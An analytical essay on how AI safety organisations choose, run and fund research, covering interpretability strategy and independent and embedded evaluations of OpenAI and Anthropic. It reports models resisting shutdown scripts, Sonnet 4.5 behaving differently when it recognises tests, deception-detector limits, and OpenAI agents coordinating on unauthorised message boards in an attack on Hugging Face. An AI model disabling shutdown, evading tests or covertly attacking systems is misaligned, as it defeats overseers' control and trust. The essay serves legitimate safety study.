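One way to address the loss of doubters is to protect staff who object. Anthropic lets employees report possible violations of its policy anonymously and gives them a choice of recipients. It promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. Its board receives quarterly updates on the reports, but Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public about them, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well the system works. When Ngo wrote his post, no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier. That could mean staff agreed with the decision, or that those who disagreed had left quietly or never joined.

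Separate teams can also keep some doubters in the organisation, because safety researchers don't have to be enthusiastic about the product. Apollo Research separates its research and product teams. The arrangement is too new to show whether it protects the research when money is short. It would be more convincing if managers also needed a board member's agreement to move researchers onto product work, since Ellen's concern is that managers can reassign people.

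#### Deciding what to publish

Before a project begins, an organisation should write a policy on dangerous findings that sets out which results the team will keep private and who will decide, because after a success everyone involved has a reason to publish. The LessWrong critic suggests registering such a policy in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted a strict version in 2018, when it began keeping its research private by default, partly to avoid speeding up AI. Ngo respects the sacrifice, but nobody knows what the secrecy prevented.

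Limiting publication reduces the rewards for capability results and the risk that others will use them, but it also hides safety results from people who could check them. A sensible compromise is to publish the safety evaluation, withhold the training method, and have one or two outsiders read the whole study under a confidentiality agreement. The outsiders could later confirm what the team held back, which would give a group like ACS some of the credit it now lacks.

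#### Looking back in public

Retrospective accounts make it riskier to offer convenient justifications, because people have to compare their reasons with what happened. Christiano wrote one about RLHF, and Ngo credits the account but finds it defensive. Geoffrey Irving, explaining his move to the UK AI Security Institute, wrote that the arguments for safety work inside companies were often correct but "uneasy to live in day to day". Anthropic's assessment of its scaling policy is also retrospective and includes failures as well as successes. Unlike most such accounts, Epoch AI's led to a definite change in the organisation's disclosure practice.

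Ngo wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to admit it when those beliefs turn out to be false. He prefers statements from individuals because no particular person is accountable for a group's statement. For example, if Amodei had publicly explained that he intended not to advance the frontier, employees and outsiders could have asked him what had changed when Anthropic advanced it.

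Public goals can serve a similar purpose. Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but it had published the test beforehand. Goals like this reward a company for doing more safety work but not for declining to build something, so they can't replace a condition for stopping.

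#### Conditions for stopping

Anthropic's experience suggests how to write such a condition. Anthropic credits its original scaling policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests. The policy worked less well where the threshold was vague and crossing it would have been very expensive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

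A small safety organisation can set a narrower condition and give someone else the power to apply it. The thirty-person nonprofit could agree to end its reasoning project if the trained model improves at ordinary AI research by at least half as much as it improves at safety research. Tests for both kinds of research would need to be ready before training starts, and an outside evaluator would run them. The nonprofit could still ask to change the condition, but it would have to persuade someone whose salary and reputation don't depend on the project.

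## How safety projects are judged, and whether to adopt developers' standards

A stopping condition only helps once an organisation has chosen a project. When choosing, a safety organisation usually wants a believable account of how the project would reduce risk, while a frontier developer wants a measurement that improves.

### How safety organisations and funders choose

Most safety organisations start with a *theory of change*, the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to reduce risk. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists the questions that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, asks himself. The first is whether he can tell a believable story in which the project makes an AI catastrophe less likely. He also asks whether the project could advance capabilities, whether he will get feedback within a week, and how easily he could leave the project if it isn't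 working. So some safety researchers already value quick results, as developers do.

Funders ask similar questions. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published six main considerations for its AI governance grants: the theory of change, the applicant's track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness, and whether the grant's size suits the fund. It weighs them "holistically", without assigning fixed points. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add theirs, and the average has to pass a threshold. Funders also try to estimate marginal impact, which is what their money would change given what other people would do anyway.

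All of this relies on expert judgement. Baig, Joren and Benton built TASTE, a benchmark that tests how well AI models predict which proposed safety experiments experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that experienced researchers would give the recorded answer in 77% of its 92 paired comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, but with so few comparisons that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Experts clearly agree more often than chance, but their agreement doesn't show that the experiments they prefer would do more for safety.

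Some people would like to rank safety organisations by cost-effectiveness, as GiveWell does for global health charities. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes an attempt that took about 20 hours over a week. Its author distinguished between checks that keep dangerous models from being developed or released and work that makes the models themselves safer. The author focused on the second kind, and on superintelligent systems, and found 13 nonprofits, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The author was unsure how to rank even those six, and asked large funders to publish more of their reasoning.

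Safety projects are hard to judge partly because their effects are too small to measure. Some people count these effects in *microdooms*, where averting one microdoom lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. A commenter on Sherburn's list recalled an estimate that it would be worth spending up to $100 million to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or $1 million per microdoom. By that standard, a $200,000 project should lower the risk by at least one in five million. Nobody can observe an effect that small, so any estimate mostly reflects its assumptions. One fund manager who had suggested using microdooms later decided that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative judgements.

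### Whether funders should write down their scores

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, stopped operating in 2025 after several large funders turned it down. Its director said he didn't know "what criteria or measurement system they're using", *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* reports. The rejection letters from Open Philanthropy and another large funder contained no scores. He wants funders to publish their criteria, award points for each one, and explain in writing whenever they overrule the total. A grantmaker told him that applicants would chase points, for example by arranging hundreds of low-quality meetings with congressional staff. He replied that funders could score the quality of the meetings too.

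He had an obvious grievance, but written scores would be useful even to funders with excellent judgement. After a few years, they could look back and see which criteria had predicted success, which they can't do with a single score like the Long-Term Future Fund's. But a funder who has no idea whether a theory of change is right won't find out by scoring it.

### How frontier developers choose

Developers keep most of their methods secret, so the best evidence comes from researchers' own accounts. *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* reconstructs the process from an interview with Sholto Douglas, who has worked at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers seem to get a computing budget for small experiments and judge the results by measurements agreed in advance. The most promising changes then go into much larger training runs.

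Developers test changes on models of several sizes because small experiments can mislead them. Many ideas have helped small models but done nothing for large ones, or made them worse in combination with other improvements. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which is based on interviews with AI researchers, notes that some methods, conversely, work only at large scale. Suppose one change lowers the error of a small model by 3%, a medium model by 1% and a large model by nothing, while another lowers their errors by 1%, 2% and 3% respectively. A developer that tested only the small model would pick the first change, even though the second helps the large model more.

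The final test is whether the change goes into a model that people use, usually quite soon. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* says language model teams work on the next model or perhaps the next two. It advises them to learn quickly, expect some training runs to fail, and not overreact when they do. But it recommends keeping long-term research separate from these teams, since otherwise nobody could prioritise it. If developers need to protect some research from their own standards, safety organisations probably need to protect more, because much of their work concerns models that don't exist yet.

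### Google DeepMind's change of approach

The clearest example of a safety team moving towards these standards is the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. It used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, so that people could explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 podcast interview that he no longer hoped to achieve this in full. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by performance on measurable tasks.

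The team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature will match a recognisable concept. The team measured how well an autoencoder could reconstruct that activity from a limited number of features. The results improved, but nobody could say how accurate the reconstruction had to be, or what a slight improvement would let people do.

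The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. They were more useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or thing. The team concluded that the method was useful but that the field was putting too much effort into it.

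Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also draws on a result from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind considers it unlikely, but worth checking, that the subtraction caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it.

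In the team's terms, suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 is a *proxy task*, meaning a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The real goal is to suppress test awareness in much more capable future models. To decide whether a proxy task is good enough, the team members ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards the real goal.

The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally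 resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

When researchers explore without a definite task, the team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They then look for a task that could confirm their findings, and drop the direction if they can't find one.

None of these examples required the team to make a model more capable. The team has adopted the developers' measurable targets and quick decisions, but not their commercial tests. It says it did not change direction to prove itself useful to Google.

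### Objections from people who want deeper understanding

A few days later, an OpenAI interpretability researcher replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that full understanding makes it much easier to work out what is happening inside a model, and that the field is still making progress. Researchers are finding simpler circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and checking more rigorously whether these explain what the network does.

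*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how projects are judged. Studying a model's internals takes more effort than studying its answers. If both approaches compete on the same task, the research that scores well will survive, and that may not be the research that taught people most. This is a real danger for an organisation that reports only one score. However, the team's proxy tasks can also test understanding. For example, if a single internal direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should stop the model refusing. Researchers can test this without comparing their method with one that takes less effort.

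In the comments, Ngo objected to choosing research by its theory of change at all. He thought this steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work, which he expects to reduce AI risk substantially. Ngo doubts that less principled work reliably does good, though he doesn't think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence.

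The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many. They think such work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it. They describe a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that explores much more freely and uses measurable tasks mainly to confirm its findings. One of its projects went on for a month or two without a definite goal before finding something useful. Google DeepMind attributes the Anthropic team's success partly to good judgement and to being among the first to study each new frontier model. Most independent organisations don't have that access, which is a reason for them to set tighter limits on exploration, although they also don't have to produce anything in time for a launch.

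A long-time sceptic of this kind of interpretability called the field's disappointing results "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and blamed them on the field's worship of genius. If the sceptic is right, the field relied too much on expert judgement and should have asked for measurable results earlier.

### Measurable gains

A measurable target causes trouble when it stops tracking the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly admits to lying in its written reasoning. Such a detector could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Suppose it catches 95% of lies with an admission and 10% of the rest:

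share of lies caught = 0.95 × (share with an admission) + 0.10 × (share without)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies that come with an admission and 10% of those that don't. If 90% of the lies in the benchmark come with an admission, the detector catches 86.5% of them. If only 10% of lies in real use do, it catches 18.5%. Raising the 95% to 99% would then add 3.6 points to the benchmark score but only 0.4 points in real use. A team that trusted the benchmark would keep working on lies that come with an admission, although most lies in real use don't.

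The team could ask someone else to collect a second set of lies and keep them hidden until the detector is finished. It could also check regularly for cases where a better benchmark score doesn't mean progress towards the goal, and replace the benchmark when it finds one. For some projects, a safety organisation should also check that scores on its measure don't simply reflect a model's general capability.

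Sometimes researchers should measure a result without trying to improve it. In the Sonnet 4.5 study, Lindsey thought it would have been a mistake to search for the adjustment that produced the most misbehaviour, because the misbehaviour rate would no longer show how the model tends to behave. The researchers could aim to suppress test awareness, but not to raise that rate. Measurable gains are therefore a good standard for a step in a theory of change, as long as someone keeps checking that the step still leads to the goal.

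### Adoption by developers

A safety method can't protect anyone if nobody uses it, so adoption looks like a sensible test. In the summer of 2026, a company that sells AI forecasts applied a version of it to 18 open funding proposals. For each one, an AI forecaster estimated the chance that by the end of 2028 a named outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. Passing citations did not count. The forecaster made separate estimates for no grant, a partial grant and a full grant from the donor:

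effect of the grant = chance with the full grant − chance with no grant

The estimate for no grant allows for other donors stepping in. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI models, would succeed if two frontier developers or public safety institutes documented using its tools in official evaluations. The forecaster put the chance of this at 21% without the grant and 31% with it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would succeed if two official government proceedings cited journalism it had supported, and the forecast rose only from 78% without the grant to 81% with it. Tarbell was much more likely to succeed, but the grant was expected to make more difference to Transluce. Developers need this comparison less because they care whether an idea works, not whether somebody else would have paid for it.

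The forecasts are rough. The forecaster didn't contact any applicants, and the outcomes are too different to compare directly. One advocacy group needed 250 parliamentarians listed on its campaign statements, while several research groups needed only two others to use their work. The company also left out projects that didn't fit the test, such as some that aim to raise public awareness. A funder who relied on adoption forecasts might stop considering such projects without noticing.

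The choice of adopter largely determines what counts as safety. Developers could count as adopters of Transluce's tools, but in the exercise the relevant adopters were other safety researchers for theoretical projects and mostly politicians and officials for policy projects. If only developers counted, they would in effect choose which problems the field works on. They have good reasons to want a cheap monitor that fits their existing systems, but much less reason to want an audit that might delay a launch. An organisation that uses this standard should therefore name the person or body whose decision the project is meant to change, which may be a regulator or an independent evaluator.

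### Speed

The right time limit depends on how long a good idea takes to show its first result. If the chance of a result stays constant over time,

chance of a result in time = 1 − e^(−weeks allowed / average weeks needed)

A good idea that needs two weeks on average has a 63% chance of producing something within two weeks, but one that needs 26 weeks has only a 7% chance. A two-week extension raises these chances to 86% and 14%. A two-week limit would keep most of the quick ideas and lose nearly all of the slow ones. Google DeepMind recommends at most one extension for a team that still has no task on which to validate its work, but it allows more time for research with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of network.

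Some questions have little or no early signal. Researchers discussed for years whether models could tell they were being tested, but models showed only minor signs of this before 2025. Future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but doesn't know enough about what they will be like to study it productively. When the available proxy tasks are this limited, it usually prefers to wait for better models.

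Waiting makes sense if a later model will allow a good test and there will still be enough time to act on the result. It is a poor plan if AI research will be moving very fast by then, or if the first clear signal would be a disaster. In those cases, an organisation can still set dates for an outside researcher to check the reasoning for mistakes and judge whether the question has become more precise. It shouldn't stop the work just because there is no experimental result yet.

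### Problems that leaders can already see

Even a useful safety method that developers adopt quickly might do harm, according to Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. The argument has three steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a legible problem appears unsolved.
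2. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Earlier deployment leaves less time for the illegible problems, which leaders won't wait for.

Suppose leaders are waiting for a solution to problem A, which will take 24 months, and haven't noticed problem B, which will take 30. They will deploy the system with six months of work on B left. If a safety organisation helps solve A in 18 months, they will deploy it with 12 months of work on B left. But if the organisation gets them to understand B, they will wait 30 months. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

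Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the risk that AI systems that coordinate very well will concentrate wealth and power, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Developers' standards probably steer people away from such problems, because there is no agreed measure of progress on them and no product team is asking for solutions. A commenter on the post wrote that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems.

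The most common reply was that leaders don't wait for safety problems to be solved before deploying AI. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. If leaders would deploy the system after 24 months regardless, solving A in 18 months would make it safer without taking time away from B. Another commenter thought that Anthropic would never delay a model over flaws in the document describing how it should behave, so improving that document would only help.

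Dai answered that the argument still applies to any problem that actually holds up deployment. That seems right, but it makes the argument much narrower. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that some visible dangers, such as hacking, now hold up deployment. An organisation that helps solve one of them should expect to bring releases forward somewhat.

Other replies concern which problems people can usefully work on. Safety problems are often easiest to solve once researchers can demonstrate them in a real model, which is also when leaders can see them. Working on a partly understood problem can also help other people understand it. Solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a less legible one, which is how Dai summarises Christiano's case for RLHF. Dai would ask Christiano whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable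 to work on.

The most sceptical commenter suspected that many illegible problems are neglected for good reason, and feared that the argument would divert scarce researchers into fruitless work. Another asked how anyone can tell people who are making an obscure problem understandable from people who are wasting time. This is a serious difficulty because measurements, adoption forecasts and early results help least with illegible problems. An organisation could take a middle course, which one commenter drew from a talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and work on problems that developers don't yet see but will probably recognise by the time they deploy very powerful systems. The developers' later behaviour would then show whether it had chosen well.

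### Scoring two projects

Imagine that a small nonprofit can afford only one of two projects for the next year. The first is a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers the model seems to know are false. The second is a theory that predicts which goals a model will pursue in situations unlike its training. Here are some invented scores out of 5, where a higher score is always better:

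| Standard | Detector | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 3 | 4 |
| Track record | 4 | 2 |
| Marginal impact | 2 | 5 |
| Low risk of harmful side effects | 3 | 3 |
| Expert judgement | 4 | 4 |
| Total on safety funders' standards | 16 | 18 |
| Measurable target | 5 | 1 |
| Quick experiments | 5 | 1 |
| Gains that grow with model size | 3 | 2 |
| Easy to stop early | 5 | 1 |
| Use in training or deployment | 4 | 1 |
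| Total on developers' standards | 22 | 6 |

The detector gets only 2 for marginal impact because developers have their own reasons to build one. Both projects get 3 for side effects. A developer might train a model against the detector and so teach the model to hide its lies better, and the theory might help developers train more capable agents.

The theory wins narrowly on the funders' standards and loses heavily on the developers'. If the nonprofit combines the totals and gives the developers' standards a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, then

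detector = 16 × (1 − *w*) + 22 × *w* = 16 + 6*w*

theory = 18 × (1 − *w*) + 6 × *w* = 18 − 12*w*

The ranking reverses once *w* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. Such a small weight is enough because the developers' standards separate the projects by 16 points and the funders' standards by only two. A nonprofit that added a few questions about measurability and speed to its application form, thinking the change was minor, could easily end up never choosing theory.

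The funders' ranking could also easily change, because it depends on a guess about what developers will do. If the nonprofit redesigned the detector to look for deception that customers would never notice, developers would be less likely to build it themselves, so its marginal impact might rise from 2 to 5. The detector would then score 19 points and rank above the theory under both sets of standards.

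### Standards that need no capabilities research

A safety organisation can avoid this distortion by using most of the developers' standards to run projects after it has chosen them. The detector team could do this without making any model more capable. It could first check whether its method does better than asking another model to read the answers. It could then test the detector on open-weight models of several sizes, to see whether it keeps working as models grow, and stop the project if the detector fails on the hidden set of lies.

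The theory team could write down which of two goals a small model will pursue after a certain kind of training, then train the model and check. It could also agree to an outside review every three months. If its predictions keep failing and it can't explain why, it should stop. A two-week limit might work well for each attempt at a proof or experiment, but would be pointless for the whole project.

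Adopting developers' standards needs more caution. An organisation can ask who would use a result and what they would do differently, without requiring the user to work for a developer. Even companies that sell safety tools can keep a separate group for long-term research, as Interconnects recommends to developers, whose projects don't have to attract a customer.

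## What follows for independent research and its funding

An independent organisation will rarely build or run AI models better than a frontier developer. It is most useful on questions where the developer has a stake in the answer. A company can investigate its own accidents, check its own safety claims and publish what it finds, but outsiders have little reason to trust favourable results. The company can also drop a good idea because the idea doesn't suit its plans.

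People were asking for outside checks well before the incidents of 2026. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". According to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), many speakers agreed that outside evaluators needed the kind of legal protection security researchers have. Two years later, evaluators still get inside access only when a company invites them.

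### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much data outside researchers can get when a company invites them in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then had them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. By the end they had about 1,300 records of what individual AI agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They estimate that this covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their shared message board in the week that mattered most.

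The outsiders therefore improved the evidence as well as interpreting it. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same gaps, but the public would have had to trust their account.

OpenAI set most of the limits, including the dates that the team could examine, 26 June to 13 July. In a shorter post of the same name, Greenblatt (2026) notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and were still compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and how good OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI and described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that description is right, the team examined part of one of those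 80 incidents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a broad description of the scope and terms. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased some of the others. It said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions.

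Three people couldn't read this much material in six days, so they left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model and copies of it had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The team saw no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might not have let a rival's model read its records.

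METR has since called for deeper investigations, which would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and test whether a developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR thinks these could take weeks or months, and also sees a use for quick, narrow investigations that establish basic facts. The August report was one of the quick investigations. The public learned a lot from it about what the agents did, but very little about whether OpenAI had dealt with the problem.

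### Safety claims and abandoned ideas

A safety claim is harder to check than an incident, because it concerns behaviour that may not have happened yet. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out that it is difficult to get test results that mean much outside the settings tested. Independence doesn't solve this, because an independent evaluator with a poor test will give an honest answer that tells people little. Funders should therefore pay evaluators to improve their tests as well as run them.

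Outsiders can also pursue an idea after a company loses interest. Rishub Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023. The next year, he and his colleagues found that people and AI working together were only modestly better at spotting vulnerabilities than AI alone. Some of the team were discouraged, so Jain left the team and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the computing himself. NDTV Profit reports that he has now co-founded a nonprofit, Sampura Research. It plans to build a "judge" of AI behaviour that might, for example, ask a person for help when its AI part is unsure, and to compare this judge with AI-only and human-only ones.

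His former colleagues may turn out to be right, and the founders accept that AI might be best at judging AI. But a company that wants to automate its oversight quickly has little reason to keep investigating whether that is true, while an independent group is free to do so.

### What outsiders lack

Independent organisations are short of computing power, access to unreleased models and money for salaries. The team investigating OpenAI took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. MATS budgets $12,000 per fellow for computing, so the same amount would cover 33 fellows.

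About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had no intention of releasing, so money alone would not have let anyone outside the company study that model.

Funders probably can't match developers' salaries for many people, but developers don't always offer more of what a researcher wants. Jain, for example, expects to have more resources for his own project at a small nonprofit than he had at one of the richest companies in the world.

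### Four ways to supply it

Grants of computing power are the simplest remedy. They let researchers run larger experiments on open-weight models without needing a developer to approve the research question. But they don't let researchers see what an unreleased model did during training.

*Structured access* means a developer lets outsiders run agreed tests or read agreed information without giving them a copy of the model. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let some outside groups test early versions of its models before release. METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's written reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it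 could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report. It designed the exercise to happen periodically, whether or not a company has a release planned.

Evaluators who work inside a company can follow up whatever they notice, which is difficult with a list of agreed tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where its staff use AI. An outside tester who only sends questions to a model would never discover this gap. However, embedded evaluators depend on the company for desks, computers and conversations with staff, as well as access to the model.

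An organisation could instead train its own models, so that nobody could withdraw its access to them. But retraining an open-weight model is often good enough, and neither approach would have helped anyone find out what OpenAI's agents did.

A funder that wants new safety methods should pay for computing power first. To hold developers to account, evaluators need structured access for routine checks, and they need to work inside the company to investigate incidents and check claims about how it trains and monitors its models. Training a frontier model is the last option to fund, because it costs the most and requires an organisation to do capabilities research.

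### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Progress since then has been real, but slower and narrower than promised.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would cover their own costs. In October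 it was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report it.

OpenAI published its own priorities for safety assessment on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its developers, since nobody may know how to fix that.

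Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people, that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already worked with would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. In practice, that can differ little from strict control, because the details that reveal how a company trains its models are often the ones readers need to judge the risk.

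OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on confidential information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make an evaluator's interviews much less useful.

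OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows how much they differ.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
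| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The limit on what Transluce may publish may be the most serious. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team will see at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released ones. Under that rule, the August team could not have published its findings about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

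The agreements also have good features. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will give a complete report to the committee that oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

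Critics disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

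Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. That report needs confirmation, but the terms of access make this possible, because finding no sign of misbehaviour in the records Apollo sees would tell it little about the rest.

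### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving pays for a large part of this independent work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving. So when OpenAI needed outside investigators at short notice, one of the organisations that could supply them already had philanthropic funding.

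Much more money may be coming. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, which he says is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He presents this as a projection, not a commitment. Both companies were planning to list in early September, and in October Reuters still described the listings as possible. It is too early for organisations to hire people in the expectation of this money.

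The $40 billion would also go to every kind of cause. If 1% of it reached AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, about 11 times Redwood's grant. The field would struggle to spend that much well at first because experienced researchers are scarce.

Developers also give money directly. The UK AI Security Institute created a research fund called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 OpenAI promised it $7.5 million, bringing the total to more than £27 million, Business Today reports. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some projects may also get computing power and expert advice. The fund covers subjects such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. OpenAI said that outside teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans, and that such work would still matter if today's main methods stopped improving.

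Sampura Research began with a request for a small grant. Jain asked Coefficient Giving to cover his research expenses, and its staff encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious proposal. Sampura has since raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, and Coefficient Giving is among its funders for the next 18 months. A funder that encourages researchers in this way can bring about work that no company wanted, but its judgement about which research to support then matters a great deal.

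### A developer as funder

A grantee paid by a developer may avoid questions that would embarrass the developer, or soften a conclusion to get the next payment. The contract can also give the developer control over disclosure, as OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath did. The risk is greatest when the grantee has other business with the developer. Suppose a consulting company earns $5 million from evaluating a developer and $50 million from selling products with that developer. An honest but damaging report would put all $55 million at risk.

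The Alignment Project protects its researchers by separating funding from project selection. The UK institute runs the selection, and OpenAI states that its contribution increases the number of projects the fund can support without influencing the selection. OpenAI provides only about a fifth of the total, so the fund could survive without OpenAI.

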